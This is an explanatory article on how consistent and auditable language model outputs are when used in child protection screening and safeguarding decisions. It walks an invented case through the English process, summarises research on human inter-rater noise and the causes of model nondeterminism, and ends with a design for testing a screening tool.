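# Consistency and auditability of language model decisions in child protection and other safeguarding work

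## What is a safeguarding decision, and where do language models enter it?

Safeguarding is the work of protecting children and vulnerable adults from abuse, neglect and exploitation. A safeguarding decision is a decision about whether and how to act on a concern that one of them is being harmed or might be. Social workers, nurses, police officers, teachers and judges make these decisions, usually with incomplete information and often in a hurry. Some of them now use language models such as ChatGPT, which are computer systems that take in text and generate more text. These systems write up visits, sort case files and, in experiments, estimate how much danger a child is in.

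The sequence of decisions is clearest in child protection, and government guidance in England sets out each step. Other countries use different names and deadlines.

### From a nurse's phone call to a court

In an invented case, a hospital nurse stitches a cut above a woman's eye. The woman says her partner threw a glass, and both adults show signs of heroin use. A girl of nine, a boy of six and a baby live with them.

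The nurse makes the first decision, which is whether to send a referral (a report of concern) to the local council's children's services. Under England's statutory guidance, *Working together to safeguard children 2026* (2026), anyone worried about a child's welfare should consider a referral, and should make it immediately if they are worried that the child is suffering significant harm or is likely to. Although the violence here is between adults, English law counts children who see or hear domestic abuse at home as victims in their own right, so the nurse rings the council.

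There, a supervisor or manager with a social work qualification has one working day to choose a response. This step is called screening, and it depends on thresholds, the levels of concern at which an agency must take a given action. The Children Act 1989 sets two. Under section 17, a child is "in need" if she is disabled, or is unlikely to reach a reasonable standard of health or development without services. Under section 47, which sets a higher threshold, the council must make enquiries if it has reasonable grounds to suspect significant harm to a child, whether the harm is already happening or is only likely. Councils, police and health bodies also publish local criteria, so those this supervisor uses may differ from those in the next county.

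If the supervisor suspects significant harm, a council social worker, a health practitioner and the police (at the least) share what they know in a strategy discussion, and the council decides whether to open section 47 enquiries. The social worker who leads the enquiries visits the home, sees the children without their parents, interviews the adults and reviews the family's history. She has at most 45 working days from the nurse's call to decide on next steps. At this stage she must judge whether the children are suffering significant harm or are likely to, rather than only suspect it.

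If they are, a child protection conference should meet within 15 working days of the strategy discussion. The parents can attend with the practitioners who know the family, and the chair is someone who does not manage the case. The conference agrees an outline plan, which for this family might include drug treatment for both adults, a different address for the partner and frequent visits to the baby. The first review takes place within three months.

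If the plan fails, the council can apply to a judge for a care order. The council must show that the child is suffering or likely to suffer significant harm, and that the harm is due to care below what one could reasonably expect of a parent or to the child being beyond parental control (Child Law Advice, *Care orders*). If it shows this, the judge must still decide whether to make the order, and the child's welfare is paramount in that decision, according to a Supreme Court summary on The National Archives website. In an emergency, the police or the council can act at once, and the meetings take place afterwards.

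Whoever decides can go wrong in two directions, by missing harm or by intervening without need.

| Step | Harm missed | Intervention without need |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | The nurse stitches the cut and tells nobody outside the ward | The nurse mistakes a parent's stable drug treatment for current heroin use |
| Screening | The supervisor closes the case because no child has an injury | The supervisor opens a section 47 enquiry where an offer of help would do |
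| Assessment | The social worker accepts the adults' account and the violence goes on | The social worker takes poverty for neglect |
| Conference and plan | The conference ends without a plan, or a later one drops the plan too soon | The family stays under a plan long after the danger has passed |
| Court | The children stay at home and one of them comes to serious harm | The court removes three children whose parents could have kept them safe |

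A needless enquiry goes through more later checks than a wrongly closed referral. A social worker, a conference and perhaps a judge must consider the case before a family loses its children, whereas a closed referral is not looked at again unless the nurse challenges the outcome or someone else rings. Community Care's *Children's social care case numbers fell last year, show official figures* gives 621,880 referrals and 224,520 child protection enquiries in England in 2023–24, with 49,990 children on protection plans at the end of March 2024. At that volume, a screening tool whose answer changed on one referral in a hundred would affect more than 6,000 referrals a year.

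Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A supervisor who opens enquiries on weaker suspicion will miss fewer children in danger but investigate more families unnecessarily. Better evidence, or better judgement of it, can reduce both errors, though never to zero. The English guidance itself states that "No system can fully eliminate harm". A claim that a tool "finds more children at risk" therefore means little without the number of other families it flagged.

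### What a language model does with a case

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The prompt is everything the model receives for a task, including the instruction ("summarise this visit under the council's headings") and the case material. From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one of these tokens, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

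Temperature is the setting that controls how often the draw lands on less likely tokens. If *z*ᵢ is the model's raw score for token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

A simple example with made-up probabilities shows how temperature works. After the words "recommended response:", a model can choose only "assessment", with a probability of 60%, or "closure", with a probability of 40%, at temperature 1. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to roughly 69% and 31%, and near zero the model almost always chooses "assessment". A run is one complete answer to one input. In this example, two runs on the same nurse's report at temperature 1 would disagree 48% of the time.

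A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. A model version is one fixed state of the trained system. Suppliers can change the version without changing the product's name, so a social worker who opens the same app in March and September may be using two different versions.

### What agencies use and what researchers have tried

By far the most common use of language models in social work is a seemingly clerical one, writing up home visits. A tool records and transcribes the visit, and a language model condenses the transcript into the council's template. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found 85 local authorities using AI transcription in social care, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its study drew on interviews with 39 social workers and managers in 17 English and Scottish authorities between spring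 and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, describe dozens of English authorities as "piloting" such tools. Whether to call this deployment or a trial is partly a matter of taste, but the notes go into real people's files either way. The Institute found the evaluation of the tools "limited and light-touch", as Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports.

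The figures in favour of using AI in social care mostly measure time saved. Swindon's council tried an AI tool in adult social care and cut administrative time by 63%, according to government figures reported in News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026). Writing up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5, and the average assessment conversation fell from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. It is hard to count the shorter conversations as a benefit without knowing whether people disclosed as much in them. The accompanying guidance is non-statutory. The uses that News Anyway lists from it are transcribing and summarising notes, translating, searching long case histories and spotting gaps in support, and they do not include rating a child's risk.

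A summary can still affect how risk is assessed, because the supervisor, the conference and the judge did not hear the nine-year-old describe the fight and depend on the written account. If the summary leaves out the fight, or contains a false warning of suicidal thoughts (CARE mentions reports of such warnings in official records), they all start from the wrong facts.

The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026) gives some indication of how widely children's services use AI. It draws on a survey from late 2025, to which 110 of 151 eligible English authorities replied. Of these, 79% used AI in children's services and 4% had an AI strategy specific to those services, according to Mondaq's *Children's Social Care Needs Safer Data Sharing*. The 79% covers AI in general, not only language models.

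The role of language models in court reports is less clear. A child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT while writing one, but a single case is little evidence of how common this is. Language models may have more influence indirectly, because social workers go back to the case notes when preparing for court, and a transcription tool may have drafted those notes.

Language models are used mainly in research to classify records, by labelling what caseworkers' narratives contain, such as drug use or a type of abuse. In *Leveraging AI to Investigate Child Maltreatment Text Narratives*, Lukmanjaya, Butler and colleagues (2025) found only a handful of attempts with language models. In one, Perron and colleagues identified substance-related problems with an F1 score of 89 to 95%. (F1 combines the share of flagged records that were flagged correctly with the share of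 relevant records that the model found, so either kind of error lowers it.) That is good performance on a fairly concrete question, but Lukmanjaya and colleagues still list unnecessary family separation as a possible result of misclassification and want the final decision to rest on human expertise.

Language models do worse on less concrete questions. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was keeping some families' cases open longer than necessary, a slow form of the second error. They used Llama 3.1, a model that can run on an agency's own computers, to find case note entries relevant to each family's agreed goals. The model could help signal progress or a departure from the plan, but it failed on cases that depended on discretionary judgement grounded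 in social work training, where practitioners would have wanted its help.

Rating risk from a referral is the use closest to the decision itself, and the evidence for it is experimental. Wilkins and Benett (2025) put predictive questions about 12 anonymised referrals to 581 social workers and to ChatGPT, then compared their Brier scores (abstract in National Children's Advocacy Center, *Using Artificial Intelligence in Child Protection and Child Welfare*, 2026). A Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. A prediction of 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. ChatGPT did better than the average social worker on 11 of the 12 referrals, but the difference was not statistically significant. The set of referrals was also small, and predicting what will happen to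 a family is a different task from deciding what to do about it.

A child may also tell a chatbot what is happening at home. The nine-year-old might type that her mother's partner throws things, days before any nurse sees a cut. This can happen without a pilot because general-purpose chatbots are already in public use. But no supervisor automatically receives her message, and no one-day deadline starts. The chatbot's reply may be the only response she gets, unless it helps her to tell an adult or the company passes the message on.

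### The older risk scores

Child protection agencies had algorithms before they had language models, and the two are easy to run together. A statistical risk model takes fields from administrative records, such as earlier referrals or a parent's use of health services, and computes a number. In a logistic regression, one of the simpler types, the calculation might be

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = −3 + 0.6 × (earlier referrals) + 0.9 × (parent in drug treatment: 1 or 0)

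With two earlier referrals and a parent in treatment, *z* is −0.9 and the estimated risk is 0.29. The coefficients are invented for illustration; developers estimate real ones from past cases with known outcomes. Anyone with the formula and the record will get the same result every time and can see how much each referral added. The nurse's sentence about the glass has no effect unless someone first codes it as a field. A language model can take in the sentence as she wrote it, but its answer may change from run to run, and no short formula explains that answer.

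The older models have weaknesses too. Bull and colleagues (2025) reviewed eleven studies of machine learning for prediction in child protection. Only four of the models took account of fairness between groups, four studies reported models that others could probably reproduce, and every study had an unclear or high risk of bias.

### Accuracy, consistency and auditability

A program can be consistent without being accurate or auditable. Suppose a council installs a filter that closes every referral in which no child has a recorded injury, and stores only the word "closed". The filter is perfectly consistent, because it gives the nurse's report the same answer whatever the day and whether she or a colleague words it. It is inaccurate, because violence at home can harm children without leaving a bruise, and these three children are now off the council's list. It also lacks auditability, which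 means that someone not involved can establish afterwards what the decision was, what evidence it was based on, and which system and which person made it. An inspector who opened the file six months later could tell that the referral was closed, but not what evidence was used or who closed it.

Accuracy is the hardest of these properties to measure in child protection. If a court removes children from their home, nobody learns how they would have fared there. If the council closes a case and hears nothing more, the children may be safe, or nobody may have checked. One can test consistency without knowing these outcomes, by submitting the same referral twice and comparing the answers.

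## Why do these decisions need consistent answers and recorded reasons?

Researchers test how consistent professionals are by giving a group of them the same vignette, a short written case, and comparing the answers they reach independently. The professionals disagree a good deal, although they are trained and often experienced, so decisions in this work are already inconsistent before a language model is introduced.

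### How far trained people agree

In *Dimensions for argument and variability in child protection decision-making* (2018), Mosteiro, Beloki and colleagues gave social workers, psychologists and social educators in the Basque Country the same case of neglect, about a six-year-old girl whose mother said she wanted to cooperate. Of the 181 professionals who explained their choice, 62% would have kept the girl with her family and 38% would have removed her. Two picked at random would disagree 47% of the time (2 × 0.62 × 0.38). Nine in ten had worked in child protection for at least six years, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

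Their written reasons are more informative than the percentages. Both groups wrote about the same things, such as how serious the neglect was and whether the mother would change, but they interpreted the same facts in opposite ways. One group saw the mother's offer as a good starting point, and the other saw it as an attempt to keep social services from taking her daughter. They also disagreed about what to do when in doubt. One wrote "When in doubt, I protect minors through family separation", while another leaned towards preserving the family in the same circumstances. Someone who holds either rule will decide most uncertain cases the same way, largely regardless of the details.

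Only about a quarter of the questionnaires produced a usable answer, so the exact split may not hold for the whole workforce. Mosteiro and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which Spanish professionals were even more evenly divided, at 53% to 47%.

A single case cannot show whether some people are stricter in general. Nordmo, Wilkins and Nordmo (2025), in *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision-making*, therefore used ten vignettes, ranging from a long account of suspected violence to a brief note from a kindergarten. In the first survey, 49 Norwegian child welfare workers rated the care described in each vignette from 1 (severe neglect) to 9 (normal care). Their reliability was .50, which is "moderate" by a common rule of thumb. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and close ratings count as partial agreement. For some vignettes, the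 ratings looked much like random numbers.

Six months later, 44 workers assessed the same ten vignettes but rated separate domains, such as alcohol and drug misuse or the risk of violence. The researchers averaged these ratings into one score per case. In other fields, splitting up a judgement this way has made people more consistent. Here reliability rose only to .54, and the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.05 to 0.13, so there may have been no improvement. Nordmo and colleagues suspect that the domains were too loosely defined. A worker rating her "concern" about a father's drinking still has to decide what counts as concern, which may be no easier than judging his care as a whole. More tightly defined assessment tools might improve reliability.

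Vignettes leave out much of a real case, including the home visit, and Nordmo and colleagues stress that Norwegian services make major decisions in teams that have the whole file. A team should even out some of the disagreement if its members challenge one another, but that doesn't always happen in real cases. In Michigan, supervisors and judges rarely disagree with an investigator who recommends foster care, according to Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*. In Illinois, where families were assigned to investigators more or less at random, Doyle (2008), in *Child Protection and Adult Crime*, found that the investigator assigned affected whether a child went into care.

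Disagreement seems to shrink as facts accumulate. In *Risk perceptions and experience in child protection decision-making*, Keddell and Wilkins (2024) showed 65 social work students in Wales and New Zealand a case that grew worse in four stages. Students who saw high risk at the start were more likely than the others to want statutory intervention. This difference had largely disappeared by the last stage, when the children told a teacher that they were regularly hit at home. The sample was small and the students were not yet qualified, but the result is plausible. It suggests that disagreement is a particular problem at screening, because the supervisor who takes the nurse's call has one working day and very few facts.

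### Strict raters and unpredictable ones

Raters can disagree in two ways that need different remedies. Level noise arises when some raters are stricter than others across all cases. Pattern noise is the remaining disagreement, which arises when a rater is harsher than her colleagues on one case and more lenient on another. The table shows both, using invented ratings on the Norwegian scale, where a lower number means worse care.

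| Rater | Heroin in the home | Mother hit, children unhurt | Nursery note about a quiet boy | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 5 (+2) | 3 (−1) | 4 (−1) | 4 |
| Birk | 3 (−1) | 7 (+2) | 5 (−1) | 5 |
| Carl | 4 (−1) | 5 (−1) | 9 (+2) | 6 |
| Case average | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Astrid is the strictest of the three, with an average one point below the overall average of 5. If she differed only in strictness, her ratings would be 3, 4 and 5, each one point below the average for that case. The figures in brackets show how far each rating is from that expectation. On the heroin case, her rating is two points higher than expected and the most lenient of the three, which her average doesn't show. Perhaps she once worked in a drug clinic and has seen parents on heroin cope.

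The variance of the three ratings is 0.67 for the first case, 2.67 for the second and 4.67 for the third. The total noise is the average of these, 2.67. Level noise is the variance of the raters' own averages (4, 5 and 6), which is 0.67, or a quarter of the total. The other three quarters are pattern noise.

Nordmo and colleagues did the same calculation on their surveys and put level noise at 24.7% in the first and 28.7% in the second. These figures are probably a little high, because a worker's average over ten cases varies by chance. The formula would give roughly 10% even if all workers were equally strict. Correcting for this lowers the shares to about 16% and 21%. Either way, most of the disagreement did not come from some workers being stricter than others.

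Feedback can reduce level noise, at least in principle. A manager can tell Astrid that she rates families lower than most of her peers do, and she can reconsider. The same feedback would not change her view of heroin, nor would it show whether she or Carl should change their judgment.

Judgments also vary because of occasion noise, in which one person judges the same thing differently at different times. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram one way in March and another in April. In the Norwegian surveys, each worker answered the same question about a vignette only once, so the pattern noise there may include some occasion noise. The two are hard to separate in people because they remember the case, whereas a language model can process the identical text a hundred times without remembering it.

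### What the differences cost

The most obvious problem with inconsistent decisions is that they treat families unequally. If Carl would leave three children at home and Astrid would seek to remove them, the outcome depends on who was on duty, and nobody could give a nine-year-old that as a reason for taking her away from her mother. Keddell and Wilkins call such variation a serious social justice issue. They argue for a basic level of consistency regardless of who decides, the family's ethnicity and social circumstances, or where in the country the family lives.

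Inconsistent decisions also mislead the people who make referrals. A nurse learns the council's threshold mostly from what happens to her calls. Suppose the council closes her first referral about violence between adults because Carl took it, but Astrid opens an enquiry on a near-identical call from a nurse on the next ward. The first nurse may decide that such calls are pointless and stop making them, while the second may start to report every raised voice, and neither will have learned the council's threshold. Thresholds also vary by place. Nordmo and colleagues cite a 2022 Norwegian study that found substantial differences between counties in how readily services investigate a referral.

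The third argument is mathematical: noise adds error, whatever the right answer turns out to be. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare judgements to shots at a target. From the back, with no bull's-eye marked, the scatter is plain even though the aim is not. Kahneman, a psychologist, gives the formula in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

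mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the gap between the average judgement and the truth, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. In the table's second case the ratings are 3, 7 and 5, which average 5. If the true quality of care is 5, bias is zero and the mean squared error is 2.67. If the truth is 6, the mean squared error is 1 + 2.67, and if it is 8, it is 9 + 2.67. Noise contributes 2.67 each time, so an agency that narrows the spread without shifting the average will reduce its mean squared error, even if it never finds out the true quality of care.

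The formula also assumes that a true value exists. That is reasonable for a forecast, such as whether someone will refer this child again within a year, but less so for how much risk justifies breaking up a family, which is partly a matter of values.

### The case against uniformity

Consistent answers can all be wrong. Suppose the Basque girl was in real danger and removal was right. Then 38% of the professionals were right, and a rule that made everyone follow the majority would have made all of them wrong. The rule would have eliminated noise, but it would also have moved the average answer further from the truth and increased the total error. When professionals disagree about a case, the child has some chance of being assessed by one who is right.

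A shared tilt can also pass every test of consistency. Baron and colleagues studied more than 200,000 allegations in Michigan and compared Black and white children with the same risk of further maltreatment at home. Calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care. If every investigator had exactly this tilt, their judgements of any one family would still agree perfectly. Nor is it obvious which way to correct it. The gap was concentrated among children at real risk, of whom 8.5% of the Black children and 4.5% of the white children went into care, and the researchers suggest that the system may be failing to protect the white ones. (They counted a new investigation within six months as maltreatment, which is an imperfect proxy, since people may report Black families more readily.)

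It isn't clear whether strict or lenient workers do better by children in borderline cases. In Illinois, Doyle found that going into care doubled or tripled a borderline child's chances of entering the criminal justice system as an adult. But *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?* (Baron and Gross, 2022) found that placement in Michigan substantially reduced adult arrests and convictions. The results may differ because the states and periods do. An agency that told all its staff to be more like Carl, or more like Astrid, would be guessing. Both studies compared similar children who happened to get different investigators, so they relied on variation that uniformity would remove. An agency with one fixed rule would have to run deliberate trials to learn as much.

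The usual reply is that a consistent error is easier to find and correct. As Kahneman and colleagues point out, shots that all land to the left suggest a cause, such as a bent gunsight, whereas scattered shots do not. This argument is persuasive when someone collects and examines the outcomes, as the Michigan researchers did. It is much weaker for closed referrals, because the council may never learn their outcomes.

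Language models make the problem larger. A model might, for example, tend to read "mother on methadone" as current heroin use, when methadone is a standard treatment for heroin dependence. A social worker who made the same mistake would affect only her own caseload, and a colleague might correct her. The model would make the mistake in every council that uses it, from the first day.

Using the same model at each stage would also weaken the later checks. If a screener misses one dangerous case in five and a second reader, working independently, also misses one in five, together they miss one in 25. If both rely on the same model and it makes the same error each time, they still miss one in five. A supplier can correct a model everywhere at once, which nobody can do with thousands of social workers, but someone has to discover the fault first, so the objection still seems to hold. It is a reason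 to keep at least one check that does not depend on the same model, and to test the model on cases where experts have agreed on the answer.

Some variation between workers reflects skill and is worth keeping. *Mechanism Reform for Task Allocation* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2024) used records from Michigan to estimate how well each investigator handled different kinds of case, then simulated a system that gave them more of the cases they handled well. In the simulations, unnecessary foster placements fell by up to 14%, and missed maltreatment cases fell too. No agency has yet tried the system, but the results count against making every worker behave like the average one. They do little to justify the existing variation, because a rota that sends the next family to the next free investigator takes no account of which cases each investigator handles well.

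Many practitioners would start with a different objection, that families differ and a good social worker responds to each family's circumstances. Unlike a baby, a nine-year-old can sometimes leave the room when a fight starts. A mother whose sister lives next door and takes the children at weekends has help that a mother with nobody lacks. A rule that ignored these facts would treat unlike cases alike, which is also unfair, and Keddell and Wilkins themselves want consistency to leave room for individual needs.

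All of that is true, but differences between families cannot explain the vignette results. Everyone in the Basque study read about the same girl, and their answers still split 62% to 38%. Consistent decisions can differ when a relevant fact differs, but someone must be able to say which fact it was. That is one argument for writing the reasons down.

### Who needs the reasons

The supervisor might close the invented family's referral with the entry "Threshold not met, no further action," which gives another person nothing to check. A fuller entry would give that person specific statements to check: "Closed. Mother told the nurse that her partner has left for good. Health visitor saw the baby on Tuesday and had no worries. Police not yet asked about earlier call-outs."

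A parent might be the first to want to challenge a decision. If the council's recorded reason for opening an enquiry were "both adults use heroin", the mother could respond with a letter from the clinic that prescribes her methadone. She can't correct a risk rating of "high" given without reasons, because it contains no claim she could show to be false. Recorded reasons matter most to parents without a lawyer, who have little else to use in a challenge.

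In court, the parents' lawyer will, and should, challenge each claim in the council's case. The lawyer will ask who saw the bruise and on what date, and whether the boy said he was frightened or the social worker inferred it. A judge who must decide whether a child is likely to suffer significant harm needs to know which parts of the account are observation and which are opinion. When a language model has drafted the notes, they may also include statements that nobody made.

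When reviewers examine a child's death, they already know the outcome, so missed signs look obvious. If the supervisor recorded her reasons on the day of the decision, reviewers can see what she knew and how she interpreted it. If she knew about six police call-outs and dismissed them, the fault may lie in her judgement or training. If the police never told her about them, retraining her will not protect the next child. Without that record, reviewers must rely on what frightened people remember months later.

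The children may read the file too, sometimes decades later. For some people who grew up in care, it is the fullest account of their childhood there is. The nine-year-old, now in her thirties, may want to know why the council sent her brother to a different foster home, or whether her mother tried to get them back. An entry of "Threshold met" would not help her, and a paragraph that a model wrote from a template, with a detail from another family, would be worse than no explanation.

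Recorded reasons also help the agency. The Basque researchers could see that people disagreed about whether the mother was sincere, and about what to do when in doubt, only because they had asked for written reasons. Outcomes alone would have shown only that the decisions differed. A manager who finds the same disagreements in her own files can discuss them with her staff or set a policy.

Recording reasons takes time that a social worker could spend with a family, and people who expect an inspector to read their notes may write for the inspector. Even a sincere reason may not be what drove the decision. The Basque professionals chose first and explained afterwards, so some of what they wrote may justify choices they had made on instinct. The same doubt applies to a model's explanation of its own answer. But a reader of the file can check some facts without knowing what drove the decision,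 such as whether the health visitor saw the baby on Tuesday.

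## Why does a model answer the same case differently, and how is this measured?

A council that sends the nurse's report to a language model twice, unchanged, may get two different answers. In a person, this variation is called occasion noise. It is easy to measure in a model because a tester can repeat the question and count how often each answer comes up. The variation has several causes, and a setting that removes one does not remove the others.

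### Random draws

Sampling is the most familiar cause. If the model answers in one word, a single draw determines the decision. Often, though, the model writes out reasoning first, and every word is a draw that affects the words after it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of runs on the nurse's report begin "The children live with a violent adult" and 40% begin "None of the children is hurt". The report supports both statements. The model recommends an assessment 90% of the time after the first opening and 30% of the time after the second. Overall it does so in 66% of runs (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3), and two runs disagree about 45% of the time. A supervisor who saw only one of these answers might find its reasoning sensible and would have no sign that another run could reach the opposite recommendation.

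At a lower temperature, a model picks unlikely words less often. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models each multiple-choice question ten times and counted an answer as consistent if the model gave it at least nine times. A small Llama 3 model answered 50% of general-knowledge questions consistently at temperature 1 and 79% at temperature 0.3. Its average accuracy was similar at both settings (61.6% and 64.5%), so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change in consistency.

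As this model became more consistent, the share of questions it answered consistently and correctly rose from 43% to 58%, but the share it answered consistently and wrongly also rose, from 7% to 22%. Larger models were much more consistent. At the lower temperature, one with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) answered 98% of the questions consistently, 80% correctly and 18% wrongly.

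### Why temperature zero is not enough

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The same prompt should then produce the same text every time, but on most commercial services it doesn't.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example. The sum (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to such a large number, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model performs a huge number of additions for each token, and small differences can build up.

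Two identical requests can get different answers because the server may process them in batches of different sizes. A batch is the group of customers' requests that a server processes together, and its size rises and falls with demand. The size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, which can change the result. Many engineers blame the chips, which do thousands of additions at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order, but that is only part of the explanation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the Thinking Machines article that the forum post summarises, points out that a graphics chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives the same result down to the last bit. Batch size also affects answers on servers with other kinds of chip, according to a passage of the article that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. The nurse's report might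 therefore get one answer at a quiet hour and another when the server is busy with unrelated requests.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, also wrote software that does the additions in the same order whatever the batch size. In its experiment, the standard software produced 80 different completions of one prompt at temperature zero. The new software produced the same completion every time but ran more slowly. Only whoever runs the servers can apply this fix, so a council that buys access to a model over the internet usually can't.

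In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) recorded token probabilities rather than finished text to see where these numerical differences matter. They ran four open models 50 times per setting on four kinds of chip. For about 90% of the probabilities, the gap between the highest and lowest value was under 0.01%, and for roughly 1% it reached 5%. Larger batches increased the variation. The choice of model or chip made little difference, but the size of the probability mattered. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed.

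The reason lies in the formula that turns raw scores into probabilities. With only two possible tokens, at temperature 1, it reduces to

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

where *d* is the first token's score minus the second's. If *d* is 0, each token has a probability of 50%, and an error that adds 0.1 to *d* raises the first to 52.5%. If *d* is 4.6, the first token already has 99%, and the same error raises it only to 99.1%. In general a small change in *d* moves the probability by about *p*(1 − *p*) times that change, which is greatest when *p* is one half.

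At temperature zero, such a shift changes the answer only if it makes a different token the most probable. In a choice between two tokens, a move from 70% to 72% has no effect, but a move from 49% to 51% reverses the choice. A near-tie can occur at any word of a long explanation, and if two runs choose different words there, each continues from a different text. Short answers should be more consistent, as Fu and colleagues note, because they contain fewer tokens that could change.

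Some of the best measurements of how often whole decisions change come from outside child protection, where developers use one language model to judge which of two answers by other models is better. This task has at least the same form as screening a referral, because the "judge model" reads some text and picks a verdict from a short list. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) reran four judge models ten times on thousands of comparisons, at temperature zero and with the version fixed. The chance that two reruns gave different verdicts ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the model and the set of questions. All four models ran on Google's cloud, and Ayyagari did not isolate the cause, so rounding and batching are a likely but unproven explanation.

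Simpler systems, at least, can be almost perfectly repeatable. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, so two runs have fewer places to diverge. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) describes a test in which five online decision models received the same 50 items twice. Four made the same decision both times on every item, and the fifth did so on 96% of the items.

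### Other words, another order, another version

Repeatability is how consistently a model gives the same decision when the input is identical. Invariance is how consistently it gives the same decision when only irrelevant features of the input change, such as the wording or the order of the facts.

A model can be repeatable, giving the same answer whenever it reads the same text, without being invariant to how the case is worded. It might recommend an assessment every time the nurse writes "her partner threw a glass at her", and closure every time she writes "she was hit by a glass that her partner threw". The model computes different probabilities for the two wordings because their tokens differ, and this would happen even on a perfectly repeatable server. Rerunning one wording a hundred times would therefore not reveal the problem.

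The wording of the instruction can also change the answer. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models ten questions each under two differently worded instructions, and ran every combination 20 times. One instruction began "You are an impartial judge", and the other asked for "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and set out steps to follow. The majority verdict changed between instructions in 5 of the 20 pairs of model and question. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because when verdicts split almost evenly, two sets of 20 runs can have different majorities even under the same instruction. But a council that rewrites its prompt to make it friendlier should assume that it has changed the tool's behaviour until a test shows otherwise.

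The order in which a model reads the answers it is comparing can also affect its choice. In the main experiment, one of Yagubyan's two models favoured the first answer, which won on 21 of 29 questions, and the other showed no clear preference. Ayyagari reversed the order in 80 comparisons and the overall winner stayed the same, but the answers came from models of clearly different quality, and the result might have changed in a closer contest. Neither experiment shows how a model treats the first fact in a referral. A nurse who mentions the heroin first and the thrown glass last might get a different answer from one who does the reverse, and the only way to find out is to test both orders.

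A model can also answer the same case differently because its version has changed without notice. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, requested most of their models by undated names and ran two experiments eight days apart, so they could not rule out that an update had caused part of the difference between the results. An intermediary had also spread their requests for one model across 11 companies' servers.

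Even an announced change of version can alter a model's judgments. Ayyagari compared two successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as judges of the same ten models. The releases ranked about 5 of the 45 possible pairs of models in opposite orders, and one release was less repeatable than the other. Ayyagari also planned to compare two versions of Google's Gemini Pro, but could not because the platform withdrew the older one during the study. A council that wanted to rerun a referral from last year might likewise find that the model is no longer available.

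### A test for a screening tool

Because the causes differ, a tester has to vary one thing at a time. The table shows such a test for the nurse's report. A full test would repeat it for many referrals.

| What changes | In the nurse's report | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The identical text, at several times of day and on several days | Sampling, rounding and batching |
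| Wording | "Her partner threw a glass at her" becomes "he threw a glass, which hit her" | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| Order | The heroin comes before the injury instead of after it | Sensitivity to position |
| Name or ethnicity | Claire becomes Amina, and the recorded ethnicity changes to match | Unequal treatment of families with the same facts |
| Version | The supplier's new release receives all the texts above | The effect of an update |
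| A fact that matters | The baby was in the mother's arms when the glass hit her | Whether the model responds to danger at all |

The last row tests whether a tool's answers are stable only because it doesn't use the details of the case. The crude filter that closes every referral without a recorded injury would give the same answer in most of the other rows. A tool has this problem if the baby in the mother's arms also makes no difference to its answer.

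Someone who knows safeguarding work should check every rewritten text, because a small edit can alter the facts. Rewording a sentence as "a glass was thrown" leaves out who threw it. Moving a sentence about the partner's departure can make it seem that he left before the violence rather than after. A new name can clash with other details, such as the family's church or the language the grandmother speaks, so the tester may have to change those too.

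Two technical faults can distort the results. Some services store recent answers and return them when a request is repeated, which makes a model look more consistent than it is. Ayyagari did not block this and so treats the measured rates as lower bounds. Answers can also arrive cut off or in the wrong format. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of one model's replies contained no readable verdict. In a council, each such reply is a referral without an answer, so the tester should report how many there were, although leaving them out may be harmless in a study of chatbots.

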